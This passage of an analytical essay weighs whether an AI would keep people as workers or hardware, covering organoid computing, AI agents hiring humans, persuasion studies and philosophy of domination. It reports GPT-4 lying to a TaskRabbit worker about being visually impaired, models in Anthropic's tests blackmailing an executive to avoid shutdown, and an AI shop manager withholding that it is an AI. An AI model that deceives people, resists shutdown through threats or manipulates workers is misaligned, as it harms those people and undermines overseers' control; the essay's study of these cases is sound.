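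Slow output matters less when a hard problem has a short answer. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and outputs 10 bits per second does 10¹⁴ operations for every bit of output. Recognising a face or noticing a flaw in an argument may require a lot of computation, but the answer can be a single word. If an AI used people as processors, it would probably use them for judgements like these.

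### The energy needed by the rest of the body

A brain draws 20 watts, but it also needs a heart, lungs and digestion, which bring the total to 97 watts. If growing, processing and delivering food takes ten times as much energy as the food contains, each brain would require 970 watts. The table shows a brain's efficiency relative to the B200, where 1 means equally efficient.

| Operations per second in a brain | Brain alone (20 W) | Whole body (97 W) | Body and food production (970 W) |
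|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10¹⁵ | 22 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2,200 | 460 | 46 |

On the middle estimate, the brain has no energy advantage once the food supply is included. But chips have overheads too. If cooling and the rest of the server double the chip's power use, and software keeps the chip busy only half the time, every figure in the table should be four times as high. The middle estimate would then slightly favour the brain, before allowing for sleep or the energy spent raising a child. The estimates are too uncertain to tell from energy use alone whether brains would be worth keeping.

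Energy might not matter much anyway. A computer that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would be cheap for expert work available around the clock. On Carlsmith's middle figure, B200 chips would need only about 440 watts to match a brain, which would cost less than 5 cents an hour. An AI also couldn't choose what a brain computes, which is the more serious obstacle to using one.

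### People as processors, without electrodes

In his 2005 doctoral thesis, *Human Computation*, the computer scientist Luis von Ahn proposed treating people's brains as processors in a distributed system, without connecting anything to them. Each person would do a small part of a very large task. He chose tasks that were easy for most people but impossible for computers.

In Luis von Ahn's ESP Game, two strangers saw the same picture and typed words until they both entered the same one, which became a label for the picture. They couldn't communicate, so the easiest way to agree was to describe what they saw. People played for fun, and their labels cost almost nothing. Von Ahn and his colleague Laura Dabbish calculated that 5,000 people playing around the clock could label all 425 million images on Google in 31 days.

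His later system, reCAPTCHA, used work that people were already doing. Websites were asking visitors to type distorted words to prove they weren't software, and von Ahn estimated that people did this 200 million times a day. At ten seconds each, that came to more than 500,000 hours a day. With reCAPTCHA, visitors typed two words, one the system knew and one from a scanned book or newspaper that software had failed to read. If they got the known word right, the system counted their answer for the other one as a vote. In 2008 von Ahn and his colleagues reported that this method got over 99 per cent of words right, compared with about 84 per cent for standard software. People deciphered more than 440 million words in the system's first year.

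Most of those people probably didn't know they were transcribing books. Von Ahn got useful computation from millions of brains without forcing or paying anyone, so an AI might be able to do the same, simply by requiring people to complete a task before they could get something they wanted.

But AI can now do all these tasks, including labelling pictures, reading old print and translating between languages. By 2014 Google had software that could read the hardest distorted words with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and in 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich built a system that solved every picture puzzle they tried from a later version of reCAPTCHA. In 2008 other researchers created Foldit, a game in which people solve puzzles about how proteins fold. About twelve years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold overtook human players at predicting the shapes of natural proteins.

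People's answers often helped to train the software that replaced them. Von Ahn's company, Duolingo, began with a plan to have language students translate the web as they learned. In 2025 he told staff that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Human computation shows that brains can work as processors for judgements with short answers, but most of these tasks needed people for less than twenty years.

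### Neurons that play Pong

Living neurons can also compute outside the body. In the best-known experiment, described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected neurons in a dish to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. They called the system DishBrain. Some of the neurons came from mouse embryos, and others were grown from human stem cells. Each array of electrodes held about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment.

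The cells received information about the game through eight electrodes. The position of the electrical pulses showed how high the ball was, and their rate, between 4 and 40 a second, gave further information about where it was. The software measured activity in other areas of the dish and moved the paddle up or down depending on which areas were active.

Neurons in a dish can't be rewarded with food for playing well, so Kagan and colleagues relied on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make what they sense more predictable. When the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered the same regular signal for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball started again in a random direction. If the theory was right, the cells would change their activity in ways that avoided the unpredictable signals,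 and so would hit the ball more often.

The researchers compared five groups over 399 sessions. Human cells played in 138 sessions and mouse cells in 101. The controls were 80 sessions with no cells in the dish, 42 in which living cells moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and 38 in which random noise in a computer moved the paddle. Only the two groups that could sense the game hit the ball more times in a row in the last fifteen minutes than in the first five. The human cells started worse than the empty dishes but ended slightly better than the mouse cells. In further tests, cells that received information about the ball but no feedback did not learn in the same way.

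The controls make it hard to dismiss the result as an accident of the equipment. But the 239 sessions with playing cells came from only 20 cultures, so they are not independent tests. The researchers also found no reliable improvement from one day to the next. The cells seemed to relearn the game each time, which would limit their use as computing hardware.

Much of the criticism concerned the word "sentience" in the title. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, whereas most people take it to mean having feelings. Fuat Balci and many other researchers objected in the journal *Neuron* in 2023 that the evidence justified neither "sentience" nor "intelligence". Their objection doesn't affect the measurements, but it bears on whether cells in a dish could be victims. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* treats consciousness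 in such tissue as an open scientific question.

The cells may be better than software at learning from little experience. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compared data from DishBrain with three standard learning algorithms and found that the cells did better when the algorithms were limited to the same amount of play. Algorithms can usually play millions of extra games easily, so this advantage would matter most where experience is slow or expensive to collect.

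### From the dish to a commercial computer

In 2023 Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and others proposed a research programme they called organoid intelligence. Organoids are small three-dimensional clumps of tissue grown from stem cells, and their cells can form more connections than cells in a flat layer. Hartung said a typical brain organoid had about 50,000 cells and the programme would need about 10 million. That is still less than an eight-thousandth of the number of neurons in a human brain. Larger organoids die at the centre because they have no blood vessels, so the researchers would first have to find a way to supply them with oxygen and food.

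The same year, a group at Indiana University used an organoid as one part of a speech-recognition system called Brainoware. It learned to tell eight speakers apart by their vowel sounds with 78 per cent accuracy. Conventional software interpreted the organoid's responses, and ordinary programs do the whole task much better.

Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, began selling a computer called the CL1 in 2025 for about $35,000. It contains about 800,000 human neurons and a life-support system that keeps them alive for up to six months. Customers can also rent remote access to the cells. The Swiss company FinalSpark offers a similar service with organoids of about 10,000 neurons each, which live for up to about 100 days. It initially charged universities $500 a month for access.

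FinalSpark says that biological processors could use a million times less energy than digital ones. That may be true of the neurons themselves, but they also need pumps, heating, electronics and regular feeding. Cortical Labs says that a rack of 30 CL1s uses up to a kilowatt, or about 33 watts per machine. A human brain runs on 20 watts and has more than 100,000 times as many neurons. Larger systems should spread the energy used for life support over more cells, but at present a whole brain is far more energy-efficient than neurons in a commercial machine.

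The most publicised result of 2026 appeared in February, when New Scientist reported that the independent developer Sean Cole had used Cortical Labs' technology to get human neurons to play the shooting game Doom after about a week's work. The neurons did better than random play but far worse than a good human player. Doom is much harder than Pong, but Cole also used conventional machine learning to translate between the game and the cells, so it is hard to say how much of the skill came from the neurons.

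Also in 2026, a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz published an experiment in which mouse organoids were trained to balance a pole on a moving cart, a classic control problem. The organoids reached the researchers' standard in 46 per cent of cases when software chose the training signals according to their performance, and in less than 5 per cent when the signals were chosen at random. They lost the skill after a break of about 45 minutes. These experiments show that feedback can shape what living neurons do, but in four years nobody has shown that the neurons can do useful work more cheaply than a chip.

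Kagan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that general intelligence based on living cells might arrive before artificial general intelligence, because biology is so efficient. Since then, conventional AI has advanced far more quickly than computing with living cells. An AI seeking better hardware could draw on a huge chip industry, but only a few small companies that grow neurons.

### Whole people or only cells

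Even if researchers made neurons into good computers, people would not become more useful as hardware. A laboratory can turn a blood or skin sample into stem cells, freeze some of them and grow the rest into as many neurons as it has room for. An AI might need a few donors, but only once each. After that, it could grow tissue without having to maintain a whole body or stop a person from escaping. Cheap tissue would therefore reduce the most that a captive's brain could be worth, as cheap robots do for a captive's labour.

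The argument that an AI would keep whole people as hardware assumes that brain tissue alone would not be enough. An adult brain has structure that cells in a dish lack, including specialised regions and the effects of twenty years of experience. If an AI wanted that structure and couldn't copy it in silicon or grow it in a laboratory, it would need people. But that structure mostly produces human thinking, so the AI would be using people for their judgement or knowledge, which it could get by asking them questions. In a related point, Vinge expected that there would be work for minds of human ability, but that those minds would not need to be human.

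An AI might also try to keep the brain without the rest of the person. In 2019 researchers at Yale pumped a blood substitute through the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours, and restored some cell activity for six hours. They saw no sign of the coordinated electrical activity that goes with consciousness, though they had included drugs that would help prevent it. Keeping a human brain fully working for years would be much harder. If it became possible, it would save most of the 77 watts that the rest of the body uses, but the brain would still be slow to train and impossible to copy.

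An AI could combine brains and brain tissue with chips, using each for what it did best. Even if chips were better at most things, neurons would still be useful if they could learn some tasks from fewer examples or with less power. An AI able to design such a system could probably also alter the cells to live longer, connect more densely and respond to its signals more reliably. Unmodified human neurons would be the obvious starting material, because they already work and laboratories know how to grow them, but there is no reason to think they would be the best.

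## How today's AI systems get people to do things

Today's AI systems sometimes need a person's help, and they have got it by paying, deceiving and persuading people. In one well-known set of experiments, they also tried threats. Present systems don't run calculations on anyone's brain without permission, but these cases are the nearest thing to direct evidence of how an AI treats people who can do something it can't. The cases support the hypothesis about AI using people only if the AI was pursuing a goal of its own, so it matters who set the goal in each one.

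### Jobs advertised by AI agents

RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, using other software.) Workers create profiles with their skills and location, and the site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. An agent can search these and post a job without opening a browser. Whoever posts the job says what needs doing and what proof to send back, then chooses an applicant and checks the proof. RentAHuman holds the payment until the work is approved.

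The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported that the site had 10,000 users within 48 hours, but described it as probably a gimmick. An AI called Symbient was offering $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying an AI had paid them to hold it. Other jobs were more practical. Semafor mentions an agent helping to run a convention, which detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. The agent identified the job and found the worker, but it was presumably serving the organisers' goal of running a good convention.

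Most of RentAHuman's customers seem to be people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings visible on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled as posted by a human, 72 as posted by an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". The labels come from users or the platform, and outsiders cannot verify them. The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 display names, so a few enthusiasts could account for most of them.

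*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) quotes the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, as saying that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents". Liteplo promotes the site as a place where AI hires people, so he has little reason to understate how often that happens. But his wording could include people who let an agent decide what to post.

An earlier study suggests that the labels can also hide automated posting. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings collected on 20 February and found that 99, about a third, had been posted through software connections but were all labelled "human". A person can also post through a script, so an AI didn't necessarily come up with these jobs. But the 9 per cent of listings labelled as coming from agents in May could be an underestimate as well as an overestimate of the true share, and a worker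 who takes a job often can't tell what kind of employer is behind it.

A job offered by a person can also be mistaken for one offered by an AI. In October 2026 somebody stood in a square in Budapest for two hours, for $70, with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." According to Pérez Colomé, Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site, had offered the money.

An AI with some money would easily find applicants. The 303 listings in February offered 12,049 places, at a median of $25 per worker, and had attracted 50,953 applications, but Mehta and Deshkumar count only 295 filled places. One of the two applied for a job, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

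Many listings require workers to reveal a good deal about themselves. In YeckehZaare's sample, 31 per cent called for proof of identity and 37 per cent for photographs. Action in the physical world was required by 75 per cent of listings with an agent or bot label, compared with 45 per cent of those with a human label. This difference does not show that AI employers are more demanding, because YeckehZaare chose some of the comparisons after seeing the data, and 30 of the 72 agent-labelled listings were for research fieldwork, which usually involves travel.

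### A shop with an AI manager

The start-up Andon Labs has let an AI manage staff. The company leased a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and internet access, and told it to open a store and turn a profit. Luna runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* reports that Luna set up profiles on several job sites and published an advertisement within five minutes. It turned down physics and computer science students because they had no retail experience, interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off, and hired two full-time workers. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026.

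Luna needed these people because it has no hands, which is also why Cotra and Lee's imagined AI population needs workers with earpieces. It has been a weak manager. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna lost track of the attendance policy it had written and did nothing for months. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs then prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and human staff reviewed the decision and carried it out.

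Headlines in August said that an AI, Luna, had fired its first human, though this leaves out the people involved at both ends of the process. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, thought a human manager would have acted much sooner. Another time, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue". An employee told Pirate Wires that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

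Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona, which hired a barista. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

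The owners of Andon Market told Luna to make money, though they may have had other purposes too. They say they want to learn how AI models behave in situations that will become common. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. On either account, the workers serve a human plan. Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer, guarantees their pay and can overrule Luna.

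This makes the shop a poor test of how an AI would treat staff if it could decide for itself. Luna doesn't have to choose whether to pay people or cheat them, because Andon Labs has already made that decision. The shop is better evidence about competence, and it suggests that in 2026 hiring people was much easier for an AI than managing them.

### A lie to a TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of an AI deceiving someone into helping it happened during testing of GPT-4, before the model's release in March 2023. OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether the model could act on its own. One task required it to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software.

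GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve the puzzle. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. The testers had the model write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and he gave it the answer.

Retellings often leave out how much the testers did. They set the task, suggested using TaskRabbit, and operated the web browser for the model, which couldn't do so itself. But they did not tell it to claim to be blind or partially sighted; the model produced that lie itself. The Alignment Research Center concluded from its tests as a whole that this version of GPT-4 could not survive and spread by itself.

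Luna's case shows that an AI can mislead people without saying anything false. Luna didn't mention in its job advertisements that an AI ran the shop, and some applicants didn't realise this during their interviews. It seems to have withheld the information to fill the vacancies. RetailWire quotes its explanation that disclosure would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". But when an applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

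Other false statements by Luna, such as its claim that the shop sold tea, are harder to interpret. Language models often make such mistakes when the mistakes don't help them get anything, so a false statement is good evidence of deception only if it does help the AI get something, as the claim about poor eyesight did.

### Out-arguing debating champions

An AI that can persuade people may not need to lie to them or pay them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June under a slightly different title, is the largest test of AI persuasion against skilled humans. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

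In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The partner was either an AI or a person, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Cash prizes went up to £1,000.

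The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's ratings compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

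The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing a partner's inaccurate claims.

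The fourth experiment tested whether persuaders could get people to act, rather than just change their opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after their conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

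The researchers chose what the AI should argue for and how. In the policy experiments they told it to supply a lot of information, and in the donation experiment they told it to explain what a gift would achieve. The results therefore show what an AI can do when someone directs it to persuade, but not whether it would try to persuade anyone for reasons of its own.

The experiments may also overstate how useful persuasion would be to an AI that wanted steady help. In September 2026 the team contacted participants again. Among those who re-rated the policies, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still larger than the human persuaders' effect, which had practically vanished. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. An AI could try to keep up its influence by talking to people every day,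 at little cost, but the experiments didn't test repeated conversations on the same subject.

The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with a stranger, and they risked at most a pound. Persuading a technician to spend his life working in a chip factory would be much harder. But an AI that needs one signature or one unlocked door may have to be persuasive for only ten minutes.

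### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, published in June 2025, put 16 models from several developers in situations where they could gain something by harming people. In the most famous one, the model managed email at an invented company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails it processed showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle was having an affair, and that Kyle planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon.

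Many models wrote to Kyle and threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. OpenAI's o3 blackmailed him in 9 per cent of runs, in a version of the scenario that Anthropic had adapted for it. Nobody had told the models to threaten anyone. In their reasoning, they often wrote that blackmail was unethical and then recommended it as the best way to avoid being replaced.

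These percentages don't measure how often AI systems blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model had few other ways to achieve its goal, and said it knew of no such case in real deployments. It also acknowledged that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together might have hinted to the model that it should connect them. Critics went further, arguing that a system trained on human stories may simply have continued the story it was given. In July 2025, a group that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute complained that research on AI scheming in general relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on proper controls.

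Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of cases when it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was being tested. This is some evidence that the model wasn't only playing along with a test, although its stated reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it believed the scenario was real.

The same finding makes results for newer models hard to interpret. Anthropic has reported almost no blackmail in this test from the Claude models it released from late 2025 onwards. Better training may have fixed the problem, the models may have recognised the test, or both explanations may be partly right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of those models, remarked unusually often that it might be in a test, and by 2026 the story of Kyle was famous enough to appear in training data.

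The target is sometimes a real person. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had put pressure on a software maintainer.

Anthropic wrote the model's goal in the blackmail scenario, as the testers had with GPT-4, but one variation comes closer than any other case here to an AI acting on a goal of its own. In that variation, Anthropic removed the conflict over the company's direction, so the replacement model would pursue the same goal as the existing one. Several models still used blackmail, though it could no longer be explained as a way to protect the assigned goal. They may have been trying to preserve themselves, or imitating characters who do, but Kyle would receive the same email in either case.

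### Ability and inclination

An AI trying to use people for its own ends would already have most of the abilities it needed to get a single favour. It could advertise a job for $25, invent a plausible excuse, or out-argue a professional. Keeping people at work is harder because it requires remembering the rules, noticing absences and checking their work, day after day. Luna failed at all of these with only a handful of staff. Newer models may well do better, so Luna's failures are reassuring about AI in 2026 but not in 2036.

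The evidence on inclination is more worrying in one respect. People gave GPT-4 and the models in the blackmail tests their tasks, but the models chose to lie and make threats without anyone suggesting it. They treated a worker or an executive as an obstacle to get round, which is part of what instrumentalisation means. An AI that lacks scruples can treat people this way while pursuing an ordinary goal, without having a secret one.

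An AI that was willing to use harmful means would keep people for use only if it also pursued a goal that no user or developer had given it, needed people's continuing service to reach that goal, and had some power over them. The workers on RentAHuman and at Andon Market could quit, and their work was part of somebody else's project or business, as is the work of people who film their own hands for robot makers. The TaskRabbit worker was useful for only one puzzle. Even in the variation where models seemed to act to save themselves, they tried to get Kyle to cancel a shutdown and had no use for him after that.

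The absence of a clear case is only weak evidence that AI systems have no such inclination. Most have little money and work under supervision, so they have had few chances to act on one, and a system with its own goals might wait until it was harder to stop. A case might also go unnoticed, because if an agent spent its user's money on a job the user never wanted, the listing on RentAHuman could still be labelled "human".

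## How bad it would be to be kept for use

An AI that kept people because they were useful would at least keep them alive. Whether this would be better than killing them depends on what is wrong with being used, and on how a future of being used compares with human extinction. These questions need separate answers, because using one person can be a serious wrong without being nearly as bad as extinction.

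### Using people and merely using them

Most philosophical writing on the subject starts from a principle Immanuel Kant set out in 1785, which scholars call the formula of humanity. Under it, everyone must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means".

The word "merely" matters because people use one another all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of waiters, who use customers to earn tips while the customers use them to get a meal. Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay that he doesn't intend to keep. The lender can't agree to what the borrower is really doing because he doesn't know what it is. An assembly-line worker who thought he worked for an ordinary robotics firm but really worked for an AI would be in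 much the same position as the lender.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of agreement makes using someone acceptable. Requiring actual consent every time seems too strict. If a doctor tries an experimental treatment on an unconscious patient because nothing else could save him, few people would say that she was merely using him. But consent isn't always enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rich man who offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend good schools if she becomes his personal slave. Even if she understood the offer and accepted it, he would still seem to be treating her as a mere tool. An AI that controlled the food supply could make a similar offer to hungry people, and it would also be responsible for their hunger.

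Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, argues that whether you merely use someone depends on how you reason. To avoid it, you have to be committed, as a matter of principle, to using them only if they genuinely consent. She imagines a genocidal dictator who picks members of a persecuted group for dangerous medical experiments. One of them agrees, because he thinks the results will do enough good to outweigh his own agony. The dictator laughs at him, since she never cared whether anyone agreed. Kleingeld thinks it would be odd to say that the dictator merely uses all the others but not him.

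By this standard, an indifferent AI that paid its workers only because forcing them to work cost more would merely be using them, even if they had all signed contracts and liked the pay.

Derek Parfit's example of a gangster suggests that this may be too harsh. The gangster regards the woman who sells him coffee as a tool, and would treat her however suited him, but he pays for the coffee and leaves. His attitude is dreadful, yet he doesn't seem to have wronged her. Paid workers of an indifferent AI might be in her position as long as paying them cost less than guarding forced labourers. Unlike her, though, they would have no police to call after a takeover.

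Kleingeld's test is also hard to apply to machines, because it assumes that whoever is using people could adopt a moral principle. If an AI can't do that, the people it locks up may be no more wronged, strictly speaking, than people trapped by a landslide. They would be just as badly off, though, and the people who built the AI could still be to blame.

Kant's rule also doesn't rank some kinds of use as worse than others. The Stanford entry leaves open whether using someone's cells or personal information counts as using that person. According to Kleingeld, Kant held that using part of a person's body means using the person. If that includes cells in a dish, an AI that grew computing tissue from a stolen blood sample would be merely using the donor, who might never notice. Doing so is surely a much smaller wrong than locking somebody up for life.

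### Seven ways of treating a person as a thing

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum draws a finer distinction in *Objectification* (1995), which is mainly about sex. She lists seven features of treating a person as an object, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*. The last three columns of the table apply her list to the man on the assembly line, the woman who answers questions in a locked flat, and a person whose brain an AI uses for calculations.

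| Feature | The person is treated as | Forced labour | Data | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | A tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of autonomy | Unable to run their own life | Yes | Partly: she chooses her answers, but can't leave | Yes |
| Inertness | Unable to act | No | No | Yes |
| Fungibility | Interchangeable with others | Mostly | Less so | Until the brain is trained |
| Violability | Something one may break or invade | If guards hurt him | If tests harm her | Yes |
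| Ownership | Property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of subjectivity | Having no feelings that count | Yes | Feelings recorded, but not for her sake | Yes |

Being used as hardware is the worst of the three uses. The AI needs the labourer to move and the woman to choose, so both keep a small part of ordinary human life, but it doesn't need the person with electrodes to do anything we would recognise as acting.

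The woman's case is an odd example of objectification because the AI would pay closer attention to her feelings than any friend could. The word may still fit. *Sexual Objectification and Two Notions of Denial* (2025) distinguishes denial in what someone believes from denial in how they behave. A superintelligence would hardly believe that she had no feelings, but it could deny them in its behaviour by keeping the door locked even though it knew exactly how lonely she was.

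Nussbaum didn't think these features always make an action wrong. In her example, using her lover's stomach as a pillow is harmless if he doesn't mind and she generally treats him as more than a pillow. But she finds treating people as tools especially troubling, because someone who does so tends to forget that they have purposes of their own. *Understanding Objectification* (Papadaki, 2012) examines whether instrumental treatment really has this special status. The answer may make little practical difference if the AI is indifferent to people. It would have no wider relationship with its captives in which it treated them as more than tools, so nothing would stop it from objectifying them in the other ways whenever that was convenient.

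### If people were the animals

People already do most of these things to animals. They own animals, swap one for another and kill them, and usually justify this by saying that people matter more. An AI could justify treating people the same way by saying that it matters more than they do.

In *Constraints and Animals*, part of his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks whether animals are mere objects and what entitles people to use them at all. He sums up a common view as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, people may sacrifice an animal if the total benefit is large enough, but never a person. Nozick suspects that animals deserve more than this.

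Later in the book, Nozick wonders whether beings from another galaxy could rank above people as people rank above animals. He describes three ranks. A being in the top rank may not be sacrificed for anyone else. A being in the middle may be sacrificed only for those above it, and a being at the bottom may also be sacrificed for its equals. People generally put themselves at the top and animals at the bottom, but Nozick suggests that people might belong in the middle. They wouldn't have noticed, because the top and middle ranks would feel the same until people met a superior being.

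Nozick then imagines visitors who went through every human stage of moral development as children, and then through fourteen more. They say their mature morality permits them to sacrifice people, for reasons people are too primitive to understand. Nozick doesn't claim to know that they are wrong. Anyone who accepts that they could be mistaken has some reason to take such visitors seriously, but a visitor who wanted free labour would presumably make the same claim.

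A superintelligent AI would be superior to people at mental tasks, which is no obvious reason for it to matter more. If moral standing comes from being able to suffer or enjoy life, an AI with no experiences would matter less than a chicken, however intelligent it was. A conscious AI with much richer experiences than any person would have a stronger claim to matter more. People who think that pigs' lower intelligence justifies factory farming would find it especially hard to object to a more intelligent AI using people.

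### A kind owner

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that computers might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the computers were kind.

Sparrow's argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see them. A master who never gives a slave an order still dominates the slave, because the master could start tomorrow.

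A friendly AI might ask people what they wanted and do it. Sparrow replies that a government's power is compatible with freedom only because citizens can contest its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. Citizens couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, and they might not understand its reasons well enough to contest them. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, points out that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable intellects.

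Sparrow also thinks people would be unfree even if an AI were certain never to want to harm anyone, because it could harm them if it did want to. They would be free only if it were unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People who lived at an AI's mercy would fail it, and would have good reason to please the AI as dogs please their owners.

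This explains what would be wrong with an AI that taxed people lightly and otherwise left them alone. These people might live well, but they would have no say over next year's tax rate. Some philosophers prefer a different ideal from Pettit's. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) discusses a critic who thinks what matters is being no one's inferior. The people taxed by the AI would not meet that ideal either.

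The best reply to Sparrow is Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), which argues that Sparrow's reasoning would also apply to a perfectly good God. Such a God could interfere in people's lives whenever he liked, and nobody could overthrow him, so anyone who accepts the argument about AI ought to hope that God doesn't exist. Many people, including some atheists, would find that a strange thing to hope for.

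Luck responds by denying that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines an AI helping people create technologies that slowly corrupt them, until they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their life of luxury. An AI that could never act against human wishes would have to let the attack go ahead, but one that dominated people could stop it. Luck thinks the future with the dominating AI is plainly better. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some degree because the children would be worse off otherwise. He concludes that people should want the most freedom they can have while leaving room for someone to interfere for the right reasons.

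Luck's reply succeeds against the claim that domination is always bad enough to outweigh everything else. But it depends on the AI interfering only when it is right to do so, and Luck isn't confident that even a friendly AI would meet that condition. Unlike children, who grow up, people under a superintelligence would also stay dependent on it. And his reply doesn't defend an AI that keeps people for use, because that AI would interfere for its own purposes, such as getting a cable threaded.

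### Comparing captivity with extinction

Captivity could be a terrible wrong and still be better than death. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor compared the two in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), written while they were at the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group concerned with preventing suffering. They reserve the term "suffering risk" for dangers of severe suffering that would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

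Sotala and Gloor argue that a civilisation could have a fate worse than extinction, just as a person can have a fate worse than death. In one study, most of the seriously ill hospital patients who answered said that being incontinent, relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than dying.

A deliberately crude sum can compare keeping people as workers with nobody existing. A mostly happy life counts as +1, never existing as 0 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. Suppose an AI keeps 10 million workers, of whom 4 million are mostly happy and 6 million mostly unhappy. The total is −2 million, which is worse than nobody existing. If 2 million of the unhappy workers became mostly happy, the total would be +2 million.

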